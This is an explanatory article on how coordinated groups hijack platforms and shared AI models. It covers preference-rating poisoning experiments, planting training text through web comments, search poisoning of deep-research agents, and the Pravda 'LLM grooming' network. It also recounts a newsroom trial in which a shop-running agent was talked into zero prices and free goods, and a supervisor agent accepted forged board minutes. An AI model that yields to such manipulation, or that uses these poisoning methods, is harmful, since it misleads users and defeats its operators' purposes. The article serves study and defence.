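# How coordinated groups hijack large online platforms and shared AI systems, and what makes such systems resistant

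## What it means for a platform to act, and to be hijacked

Many online services combine input from very large numbers of people into a single behaviour that affects every user. A social network ranks posts by what its users clicked and shared, a company adjusts a chatbot in response to users' ratings, and an online community votes on how to spend a common fund. Because these services depend on their users for information, the users have some influence over them. One person's influence is usually negligible, but a coordinated group can have much more, occasionally enough to make the service serve the group's aims.

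Research on the problem is scattered across several fields. Computer security researchers study attacks on the data that models learn from, and communication scholars study organised manipulation on social media. Since 2023, researchers in one branch of machine learning have studied much the same tactics as tools for workers and consumers.

### The parts of a platform-scale agent

"Platform-scale agent" is a working label for a service of this kind, not an established term. Its participants are the accounts, run by people or programs, whose messages, ratings, votes, edits or data feed into it. An aggregation rule, such as an average, a vote count or a model's training run, turns these inputs into what the system does. The result is a single behaviour that reaches all participants. A personalised feed fits this description even though people see different posts, because one model ranks the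 posts for everybody.

In a ranking feed, the inputs are views, shares and comments, and the rule is a model that predicts what each person will respond to and sorts posts accordingly. When a chatbot learns from ratings, the developer trains the model to give more of the kind of answer users liked, and every later user talks to the adjusted model. Nobody can easily tell how much a given rating counted. A treasury run by vote is more transparent because anyone can work out how many votes a payment needs. Its rule is a vote count with a threshold, and its behaviour is a payment.

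Calling these systems agents needs some defence. In *Group agency*, List and Pettit argue that some organised groups, such as companies, churches and states, are agents over and above the people who compose them. According to *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021), any agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings in line with both. List takes group agency literally because social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without attributing aims to them, which gives provisional grounds for thinking that the aims are real. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent because, as *Collective Wisdom* explains, they lack a procedure for forming a joint judgement (in other words, an aggregation rule), such as a vote or a deliberation protocol.

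A ranking feed meets List's conditions for agency, but only minimally. Its predictions serve as beliefs, the quantity that engineers set it to maximise serves as a goal, and ordering posts is its action. List also counts sophisticated AI systems as agents, and suggests that group agents are AI systems with social hardware. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) sets a more demanding standard, which requires members to go along intentionally with a spokesperson or a constructed voice so that the group can make and honour commitments. A feed doesn't meet this standard, because the people scrolling through it haven't agreed to anything of the kind. Saying that a platform "acts" therefore means only that it has information, a goal and effects, and implies nothing about whether it has responsibility or experience.

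The coordinated group that steers a platform is usually not an agent even in this thin sense. List points out that when workers strike, the individuals are still the agents, although they bring about a joint effect. A fan club that wants to push one song up a chart only has to agree on the song, and doesn't need a constitution or a view on anything else.

### Where a group can push

A coordinated group consists of participants who choose their inputs together in order to move the outcome. The standard model of its power comes from Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. Let α be the group share, the fraction of participants (or of data) that the group controls. If P₀ is the distribution of data that people would ordinarily produce and P* the distribution of the group's altered data, the platform learns from the mixture

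P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀.

The critical mass is the smallest α at which some strategy reaches a given level of success. On a large platform, one person's α is close to zero, so acting alone rarely changes what the model learns.

The participants in this model are accounts, so there are two ways to raise α. A group can recruit people, or one person or organisation can run many accounts that pass for separate people, which is called a Sybil attack. The aggregation rule treats a thousand recruits and a thousand fake accounts alike unless it is designed to distinguish them.

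The most direct way to hijack a system is through its current input. In June 2020, fans of Korean pop music flooded hashtags such as #WhiteLivesMatter with video clips of their favourite performers. The Intercept (2020) reported that they drowned out any serious engagement from white supremacists. The fans didn't have to alter the platform's software, but they had to keep posting. The best-known case involving an AI model is Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that users provoked into posting abuse within a day of its release in 2016.

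A group can also poison a system by planting data or ratings so that a model trained on them behaves as the group wants. The effect can outlast the campaign, since the planted pattern stays in the model until someone retrains or repairs it. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated a related but milder technique, in which fans add one agreed song to their existing playlists and a music recommender later trains on those playlists.

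A third opening is the way a system counts inputs. Suppose a three-member treasury funds a project only if it is both affordable and useful. Ana thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is affordable but useless, and Chloe thinks it is useful but too expensive. If they vote on each condition separately, each passes by two to one and the treasury pays. If they vote directly on whether to pay, the proposal fails by two to one. Under the first rule, Ben can block the payment by dishonestly voting that the project is unaffordable. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List characterise the rules that are immune to such misreporting and prove an impossibility result similar to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that with three or more possible outcomes, every voting rule short of dictatorship sometimes rewards a dishonest vote. Voting systems therefore normally leave some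 room for manipulation, and designers mainly choose how much there is and who can use it.

Cut-offs also reward concentrated effort. If a recommender shows only its ten best matches, a group promoting a song gains more by focusing on a few contexts where the song can reach the top ten than by spreading its effort evenly. Other rules work against blocs. For example, Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, gives weight to approval from raters who usually disagree with each other.

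The last way to hijack a platform is to gain the power to make its rules. If anyone can buy the tokens that carry votes, a group with enough tokens can rewrite the aggregation rule itself and then has little need to game it.

### Telling hijacking from collective action

A system is hijacked, or captured, when a coordinated group makes it serve the group's aim against the purpose it was built for. Ordinary disagreement is not hijacking, so a film's rating is working as intended if it falls because a million people separately dislike the film.

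The term also doesn't cover a user who tricks their own assistant into breaking its rules, as long as the effect stays within that user's conversation. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, observes that AI security has concentrated on attacks against single systems, such as these "jailbreaks", and that coordinated attacks can look innocuous when an overseer examines each step separately. The boundary is not exact, because one person can sometimes reach everybody without help. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, recounts how a technology journalist published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters on a personal website, and leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. This is best treated as the limiting case, in which the group has one member and the system gives a single unverified page far too much weight.

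Open collective action is harder to separate from hijacking, because the two often use the same technique. Campaigners have long discussed "data strikes", in which users withhold or alter their data to gain leverage over a company, and *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) places algorithmic collective action in that tradition. Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because people are legitimately pursuing interests that differ from the firm's, but they acknowledge its technical similarity to data poisoning. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) says the closest match is targeted poisoning, which alters training data to obtain one specific outcome. One person with many playlists could use the playlist method for private gain, and so could an artist who is already famous, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) warns. *Sync or Sink*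 (2025) gives a similar warning about malicious uses. The line between collective action and hijacking therefore has to be drawn on grounds other than the mathematics, and three candidates recur: hidden coordination, false identities and harm to the system's purpose.

Hidden coordination looks promising at first. In September 2020 Twitter and Facebook acted against accounts linked to Turning Point Action, an affiliate of a conservative American youth organisation. McGregor (2020), in *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?*, recounts that the Washington Post had traced their comments on news posts to a broad effort led by the organisation. Readers could not have known that these seemingly separate opinions had one organiser. Yet three months earlier TikTok users and K-pop fans had reserved tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa with no intention of going. One participant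 told the New York Times that "we kept it on the quiet side", a remark reproduced in Discourse Blog's *What the K-Pop Stan Stories Are Missing*. Many people who condemn the first campaign enjoyed the second. (Its effect is uncertain: NPR reported that only a few thousand supporters came to the 19,000-seat arena, but that nobody knows how much of the shortfall to credit to the prank.)

Openness does not settle whether a campaign counts as hijacking either. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, publicly urges people to feed corrupted text to the crawlers that gather training data for AI companies. Futurism describes its aim as sabotaging the models trained on that data. The campaign is public, but it works only if the crawlers collect the corrupted text as ordinary writing.

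Platforms have relied most on testing for false identities. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy now defines "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as a sophisticated form of deception in which false identities are central. Earlier versions also prohibited misleading people about how popular a piece of content was, but the current text lacks that clause. Rogers and Righetti (2025) conclude in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?* that, as the definition narrows, some activity it would once have covered can stay on the platform. However, under a separate rule, *Inauthentic sharing*, Meta reduces the distribution of posts that a coordinated network has artificially boosted.

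Querdenken, a German movement that opposed covid restrictions, is a hard case here. Facebook shut down large parts of the movement's network in September 2021 under a new policy on "coordinated social harm", aimed at groups that do not violate its rules against inauthenticity, as The Nation (Thailand) reported in *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021). Facebook had evidently concluded that accounts could pass the identity test and still do organised damage. The test can also flag harmless accounts, since on many forums everyone uses a pseudonym. Giglietto, in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, notes that scholars have begun to prefer "manipulation" to "inauthenticity" partly for this reason. *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* (Thiele, Milzner and colleagues, 2025), for instance, defines the problem as the orchestrated use of multiple accounts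 to increase visibility and deceive audiences. A false name alone has little effect on an aggregation rule, but one person using twenty names has a large effect because the rule counts that person twenty times.

The remaining test for hijacking is whether the group harmed the system's purpose. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner ran the playlist experiment on a public version of the model behind the streaming service Deezer. Each fan changed a playlist by only one song, a limit the researchers call an authenticity constraint and contrast with "shilling" attacks, which inject fake profiles. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, a recommendation of its song displaced an otherwise relevant song in fewer than 15% of cases. Listeners still got music that suited them, so by this test the fans did not hijack the system. The hashtag flood was a hijacking by the same test, because a hashtag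 exists to gather posts on a subject and the fans made several of them useless for that. They did so openly and in a cause that many people supported.

This third test is the most defensible of the three, provided that "purpose" means the service participants generally rely on, not the operator's profit. Otherwise every successful strike would be a hijacking. Suppose freelancers plant a hidden pattern in their résumés so that a gig platform's software tags them with a skill. If they have the skill and the software kept missing it, clients lose nothing. If they lack it, clients who search by that tag hire the wrong people, and the campaign has hijacked the tagging system. This is true even if the workers' grievances are just, because hijacking in this sense describes what happened to a system and leaves open whether the group was right to do it.

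The test still requires judgement about what a service is for, and operators will tend to judge in their own favour. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020), Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive behaviour. The legal scholar evelyn douek went further, saying that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree" and that defining them is far from value-free (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?*, 2020). Concealment and duplicate accounts are still useful as evidence, because many aggregation rules assume that inputs are independent reports from separate people. Both practices break that assumption and keep everyone else from seeing that it has been broken.

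### Resistance as a price

No open system can resist every group, so resistance is a matter of degree. A system resists an attacker when the least the attacker must spend to move the outcome by a given amount (C) is greater than what that movement is worth to the attacker (V). The same rating site may resist a bored teenager but not a hotel chain, which has more to gain from changing the ratings.

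The share of accounts a group needs gives a first estimate of C. On a platform with N honest accounts, a Sybil attacker who wants a share α of all accounts needs αN/(1 − α) fake ones. If there are a million honest accounts and the critical mass is 1%, the attacker needs about 10,100. At an illustrative price of ten cents each, they would cost about $1,010, which is too much to spend on a prank but very little for someone trying to take a million-dollar treasury. A fan club with real members doesn't have to buy accounts, but it has to find and coordinate its members.

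Prices of this kind are partly observable. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, tests social networks against commercial sellers of fake engagement. Its report *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) includes among its criteria the cost of these services and the platforms' success in blocking and removing fake accounts. The price of a thousand fake likes is only part of C, since the likes may not change the ranking at all.

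If the operator detects the attack with probability q and reverses its effect, the attacker's expected gain falls from V to (1 − q)V. An attacker who stands to gain $5,000 would spend the $1,010, but not with an 80% chance of reversal, which cuts the expected gain to $1,000. Exposure may also bring sanctions or a loss of reputation, which raises C. Miriam Milzner, one of the researchers behind the work on attributing manipulation, told the Weizenbaum Institute that the effort put into disguising a campaign reveals what its backers stand to lose. An anonymous prankster has little to lose, so the threat of exposure adds almost nothing to C.

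## Steering an AI model that many people use

People can influence a shared AI model by talking to it, by rating its answers, and by publishing text that it later processes. An attacker needs only time to talk to the model, but the effect usually ends with the conversation. Ratings and published text work more slowly, but they can change the answers the model gives to people who never encounter the attacker.

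### Conversation

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company gave it the persona of a 19-year-old American and meant it to learn from the people who talked to it. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours, many of them racist or otherwise abusive, before Microsoft took it offline. A spokesperson told eWEEK that some users had made a coordinated effort to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". PCWorld reported that Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, then apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people".

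Many of Tay's worst tweets appeared because a user could tell it to repeat something, and it would post the sentence publicly under its own name. This required no learning by the bot and no cooperation among users.

Repetition doesn't explain all of Tay's offensive replies. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up, although nobody had dictated that answer. Tay may have picked it up from earlier conversations or from text it was trained on before its release. PCWorld noted a common belief that Tay also "learned" the phrases it repeated and reused them later, which would mean that a few users had changed its replies to everyone else. Lee did not explain how the attack worked, so this remains unconfirmed. Microsoft also did not reveal whether the repeating function was built in or learned, or how many accounts took part. Some of Tay's replies were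 so alike that reporters suspected staff of editing them during the day. The case is good evidence that users can easily get embarrassing replies from a public bot without adequate filters, but it doesn't establish how large a group must be to retrain one.

Almost ten years later, journalists at the Wall Street Journal outwitted an AI agent that ran a small shop. The agent, Claudius, was a customised version of Anthropic's Claude. It ordered stock, set prices and haggled with customers in a shared Slack channel, starting with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit. According to the Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), while only a handful of people could write to Claudius, it was strict and refused to order a PlayStation or sell cigarettes.

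Claudius's resistance weakened after the channel opened to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius announced a two-hour giveaway. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then cited a made-up company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, so it cut all its prices to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

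After a week the newsroom moved to a second version, which had a newer model and a supervising agent called Seymour Cash. Long forged documents, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius warned Seymour that the minutes looked fabricated, and Seymour demanded confirmation from named members of staff. After more discussion between the two agents, Seymour accepted the minutes anyway and everything was free again. Claudius's warning did not prevent this because no fixed rule outside the conversation determined who could change the prices.

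Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, the startup that built the shop, told The Wall Street Journal that the accumulated messages may have filled the model's context window and made it easier for the model to lose track of its goals. A context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude.

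Similar shops in Anthropic's own offices did better over time. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request. The company also improved Claudius's prompts, let it see what each item had cost, and gave it a way to collect payment before ordering. A separate agent took over custom merchandise, leaving Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

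The supervisor, Seymour, was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic says both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots, and it suspects that much of the trouble came from training the model to be helpful. The company also acknowledges that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker attacks, which is partly why it brought in the newsroom. By Anthropic's account, Claudius became much better at dealing with honest customers but was still easy for determined tricksters to exploit.

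Some colleagues in the newsroom teamed up in small groups to outwit the agent, but one or two people made the decisive moves. Claudius had no rule for weighing one customer's message against everyone else's, so a single persuasive person could change the prices for all 70. At Anthropic, while staff were choosing a name for the supervising agent, an employee invented a bloc of voters, claiming that an entire part of the organisation had voted for one suggestion. Claudius accepted the claim without evidence and went on to announce that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, until the project's overseers stepped in. If Claudius had counted votes, the employee would have needed real supporters or fake accounts.

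People were invited to stress-test both shops, so nobody was wronged. The newsroom trial still counts as a hijacking because a few customers changed how the shop behaved for everyone and bankrupted it.

### Ratings

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers then use preference training to make its answers more like the ones people want. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question, and a separate scoring model learns to predict their choices. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that people prefer A is

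exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

Some newer methods don't use the scoring model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes each pair of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, using the model's starting version as a baseline. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't need pairs and can learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer.

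Developers have had reasons to consider users' ratings low-risk. Each person's ratings are a tiny part of the total, and many researchers thought preference training mostly changed a model's tone and style. Users also only rate the model's answers and can't write their own. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether these protections are enough.

The attacker is an ordinary user who controls only the prompts and the ratings. They word the prompts so that the model gives a false answer about half the time, then approve the false answers. The attack needs this mix to work well, because the attacker can't approve a false answer that the model never gives, and training has little left to change if the model always gives it. The attack succeeds if the model later gives the same false answer to people who ask an ordinary question.

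Hillel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and checked the results on a second model of similar size. They used KTO and a training set of 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. To see how much preference training could change at all, they began with an attacker with privileged access who could put false answers directly into the training set. The trained model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a short test of general ability hardly changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who looked only at such scores would have missed the attack.

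The ordinary user had less success. The model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 51% or 65% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the form of the attack, up from 5% beforehand. But multiple-choice questions overstate the attack's effect because they show the model the false claim. On open-ended questions, the model returned to its original answer in every test with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of its open-ended answers contained false content.

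Bad programming habits were easier to plant. After training on the standard set of 2,000 examples, the model wrote code with the chosen security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model towards something it already knows how to do than to override its knowledge with a new fact. The attack was much weaker under DPO than under KTO, although the paper describes the results as comparable. Under DPO, the effect was 11% on multiple-choice questions, relative to the model before training, and 5% on open-ended ones.

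These experiments don't show how vulnerable commercial chatbots are. They used small models and simulated feedback, with none of the filtering a provider might apply, such as discarding strange conversations or limiting the number of ratings per account. The team also tried its prompts on GPT-5, which gave the planted answer 43% of the time. But nobody retrained GPT-5 on the ratings, so this result shows only that a much stronger model will produce false answers for an attacker to approve.

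Studies seem to disagree on whether a larger crowd of honest users would drown out the attack. Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. In a test with fake financial news, after 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34%. But *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites an earlier proof that an attacker who poisons preference data by adding new comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

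The two results probably differ because the attackers have different goals. In the proof, the attacker wants to replace the model's whole pattern of behaviour, which every honest comparison helps to preserve. The other attack targets subjects such as an invented animal or a made-up headline, which honest users have rarely rated, so their feedback does little to counteract it. If this is right, having many users protects a model's general behaviour much better than its answers on obscure subjects.

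Yang and colleagues themselves study an attacker who reverses existing ratings, as a group of dishonest annotators might. They analyse a simplified form of DPO in which the model's preferences are a linear function of fixed features of each answer. Reversing one rating then pushes the training by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, whatever state the model is in. The attacker has to find a set of ratings whose pushes add up to the desired change. Let G be the size of the total push required, and let β be a setting that scales the effect of each comparison. One reversal contributes at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least

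G / (2β)

reversals. If G is 50 and β is 0.1, for example, the minimum is 250. The true number may be much higher, since the available pushes may point in unhelpful directions, and sometimes no combination works. Yang and colleagues provide two methods of searching for a good combination, as well as conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can succeed.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, the same team (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) use this analysis to design a defence. They calculate how much reversing each comparison could change the training, then remove the K comparisons with the largest potential effect, where K is the maximum number of reversals the developer expects. A gentler version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight. Neither version involves identifying dishonest ratings.

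This produces an influence bound, a guaranteed limit on how far a group of a given size can move the outcome. For a dataset of N comparisons, removing K of them changes the average training signal by at most 4βK/N, even if nobody attacks. An attack can add at most Kδ/(N − K), where δ is the largest potential effect among the remaining comparisons. The developer accepts the first change in exchange for protection, and it may be significant because the removed pairs are those whose answers differ most. The developer also has to guess K. The guarantees apply to the simplified model, and experiments on more realistic ones are only preliminary. They cover reversed ratings in a fixed dataset, but not attackers who contribute new conversations, like the one in *LLM Hypnosis*.

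### Text the model reads

Developers train models on huge collections of web pages, and many chatbots also search the web while composing an answer, so planted text can reach a model at either stage. Text planted for training has no effect until a developer collects it and trains a new model. If the text is meant for search, it can work as soon as a search engine indexes it, but it stops working once the page disappears from the results.

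Attackers can use comment sections to get text into the training data of companies they have no connection with. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for training language models, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of those pages, they replaced the real comments with planted text. The planted text survived conversion to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages passed the usual filters for language and quality. The overall chance of inclusion is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

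At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, which earlier research found was enough to plant a hidden trigger. Automated commenting could reach that many pages. The attack is probably harder than this, though, because the estimate counts every page with comments as open to the attacker, while many sites require an account or moderate what people post.

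Graf and colleagues also trained small models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that favoured one company over a rival, and the models came to favour that company too. Later training to follow instructions removed much of this bias, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while the two largest kept less than 15%. This is mildly reassuring about commercial models, which are far larger, but the experiment doesn't show whether the trend continues at their scale.

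Search gives an attacker a more direct way to influence a model's answers. Deep-research agents turn a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that on many consumer topics an attacker doesn't need to predict those searches, because differently worded questions kept leading the agents to the same few forum threads and videos. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook supplied between 17% and 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved. One of the agents retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions about products.

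The Cornell Tech researchers tested the attack in a sandbox because they considered it unethical to plant false recommendations on the live web. Their software intercepted search results before they reached the agent. If the results included a chosen forum page, the software added about 13 words promoting an invented business or product to the excerpt the agent would read; otherwise, it added nothing.

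Depending on the agent, the altered page came up in 57% to 76% of runs, and 22% to 37% of all reports mentioned the invented name. In runs where the agent received the planted text, 38% to 51% of reports mentioned it. The attack also worked when the agents read entire Reddit threads. A longer passage at the end of a thread made up less than 4% of the text they retrieved, but when agents received that passage, 30% to 53% of their reports still mentioned the name.

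Success varied with the subject and the agent's design. Once the planted text had reached the agent, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 30% at most. The most resistant agent, OmniThink, selected only the passages most relevant to each part of its report, which sometimes left the planted text out.

The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested relied on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might be harder to fool. The researchers could not run the same test on commercial products without posting on real sites, so they could only count those products' citations. User-generated sites accounted for 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in those from OpenAI Deep Research, so the two products may differ greatly in how exposed they are.

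Companies already have an incentive to try this. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes an industry that places promotional content on the sites AI tools cite most. One Reddit forum, r/biohackers, banned discussion of peptides because disguised advertising had overwhelmed it. A moderator there described a thread that began with a request for cholesterol advice and ended with a link to an app, with some of the comments apparently written by bots. These reports show that people are manipulating the forums, but not how often they change an AI tool's answers. To estimate the possible damage, Zhang and colleagues ran 460 questions about medical supplements through one of their agents in the sandbox. The agent received the planted text in 21.5% of cases and recommended a nonexistent compound in 10%.

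One person can carry out the attack alone, but a group can improve the odds by planting text on several pages or voting a comment to the top of a thread. When the researchers targeted three pages instead of one, the share of all reports that mentioned the invented name rose for every agent. For Co-STORM, it rose from 31% to 41%.

The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated sites. In a test with Co-STORM, this reduced the average number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2 and the average quality score from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking these sites degrades the reports. They warn that their scores may not reflect the value of first-hand experience, which is often why people consult a forum. But the measured loss is very small, and blocking seems worthwhile for medical or financial questions.

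Filters that look for suspicious text did badly. The planted passages were more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so a filter that removes awkward or garbled writing would discard the honest posts first. Checking the finished report didn't help either, because a poisoned report differed less from its clean version than two clean reports on the same topic did from each other. Developers could have another model screen every forum excerpt, which would increase model calls by 7% to 11%. However, a fake restaurant recommendation can read just like a real one, and Zhang told 404 Media that moderators can hardly forbid people to recommend restaurants. Reddit says it has long experience of removing coordinated manipulation and will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human runs them.

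### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that pose as news outlets and spread pro-Kremlin claims. It produces no original reporting and republishes material from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. The network published about 3.6 million articles that year. In 2025 it published 6.3 million across nearly 300 active sites, according to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources.

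The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that the network seemed to target chatbots more than human readers. It named the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. The tactic resembles a Sybil attack, since one operation that repeats a claim on hundreds of sites can pass for hundreds of separate sources.

NewsGuard soon reported that the tactic was working. In March 2025 it questioned ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of responses, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%, according to infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

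*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) disputes this interpretation. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots from two locations, asking each question four times, and collected 416 responses. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, mostly without endorsing the claim. Nearly all the citations followed very specific questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The researchers therefore blame data voids, subjects on which reliable information is scarce, and conclude that a chatbot cites a Pravda site when its search finds little else. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it.

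The criticism of NewsGuard's method is a good reason not to treat 33% as the rate an ordinary user would encounter. The argument against grooming is less convincing. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations across many kinds of question, but an operation with limited influence would do best on subjects that nobody else covers. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many of these gaps, deliberately or not. Alyukov and colleagues also note that someone can create a data void artificially. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation, cites research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids. Lawfare attributes some failures to accidental exposure and others to deliberate corruption.

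These audits also can't show how the false claims reach the chatbots. Grooming in the original sense would change what a model learns in training, whereas a chatbot that cites a Pravda page has usually found it through a search. Developments in 2025 suggest that search matters a great deal. NewsGuard found that the rate at which chatbots spread false information doubled in the year to August 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the increase to companies connecting chatbots to the web and making them less likely to decline a question, two changes that also made them more useful.

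More recent measurements are mixed. In late April 2026 NewsGuard tested the free version of Claude, which had previously been among the best performers in its audits. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, report that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers (15%) to questions of the kind typical users ask, and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. The sample is too small to establish a trend. In the same article, Marc Faddoul, director of the nonprofit AI Forensics, says that articles exposing sites in the Pravda network may push them up the search rankings, because search engines treat links as a sign of importance.

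The newest and broadest comparison is more favourable to chatbots. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026 they asked six popular chatbots two questions about each claim, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. On average the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. They were also less likely than ordinary search results to leave a false claim entirely unchallenged, although the AI summaries that appear above search results were more likely to do so. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. That is a fair point about how often people meet such falsehoods, but rare questions are also the ones on which a propaganda network has the best chance of success.

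The evidence so far suggests that the Pravda network can influence chatbots' answers where it has little competition, but has not captured chatbots in general. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper that found AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

A government that controls most of the press in a language can get AI tools to repeat its false claims without creating any fake websites. NewsGuard tested 11 AI tools on false claims favourable to China (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*). The tools repeated the claims in 33% of responses to typical questions in Mandarin and 24% in English, a gap that NewsGuard attributes mainly to differences in the sources available.

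Developers can block known propaganda sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on developing a multilingual model, describes removing the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from the training data. Blocking takes little effort, but the operators can move their material elsewhere. The Decoder reported that after Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK. Adding reliable information where it is missing is harder to get around. Wack and other researchers found that models did much better on questions about false claims when their training data included fact-checking articles. However, somebody has to write those articles, and propagandists using generative AI can produce new claims much faster than fact-checkers can investigate them.

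## How small a group can steer a learning algorithm

The Pravda network seems to have the most influence on subjects that few other sites cover. The theory of algorithmic collective action gives a mathematical reason to expect this. A tiny group can teach a model a pattern that almost nobody else uses, but to overturn what thousands of other people have taught the model, a group needs to match their numbers.

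### Planting a rare signal

In Hardt and colleagues' theory, a firm trains a classifier, a model that assigns a label to each input, such as a skill to a résumé. A coordinated group supplies a share α of the training data. Each member adds an agreed signal to their input, such as unusual formatting in a résumé or an invisible watermark in a video, and changes the label to the one the group wants. The firm then trains on the altered and ordinary data together. The group's success, S(α), is the probability that the trained classifier gives the group's label to an ordinary input with the signal added.

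How hard this is depends on two properties of the ordinary data. The signal's frequency, ξ, is the fraction of ordinary inputs that already carry it. The gap, Δ, measures how strongly those inputs favour a different label. If 70% of ordinary résumés with the signal belong to accountants and 20% to programmers, a group that wants the label "programmer" faces a gap of 0.5. When the gap differs between versions of the signal, Δ is the largest gap, which can't exceed 1.

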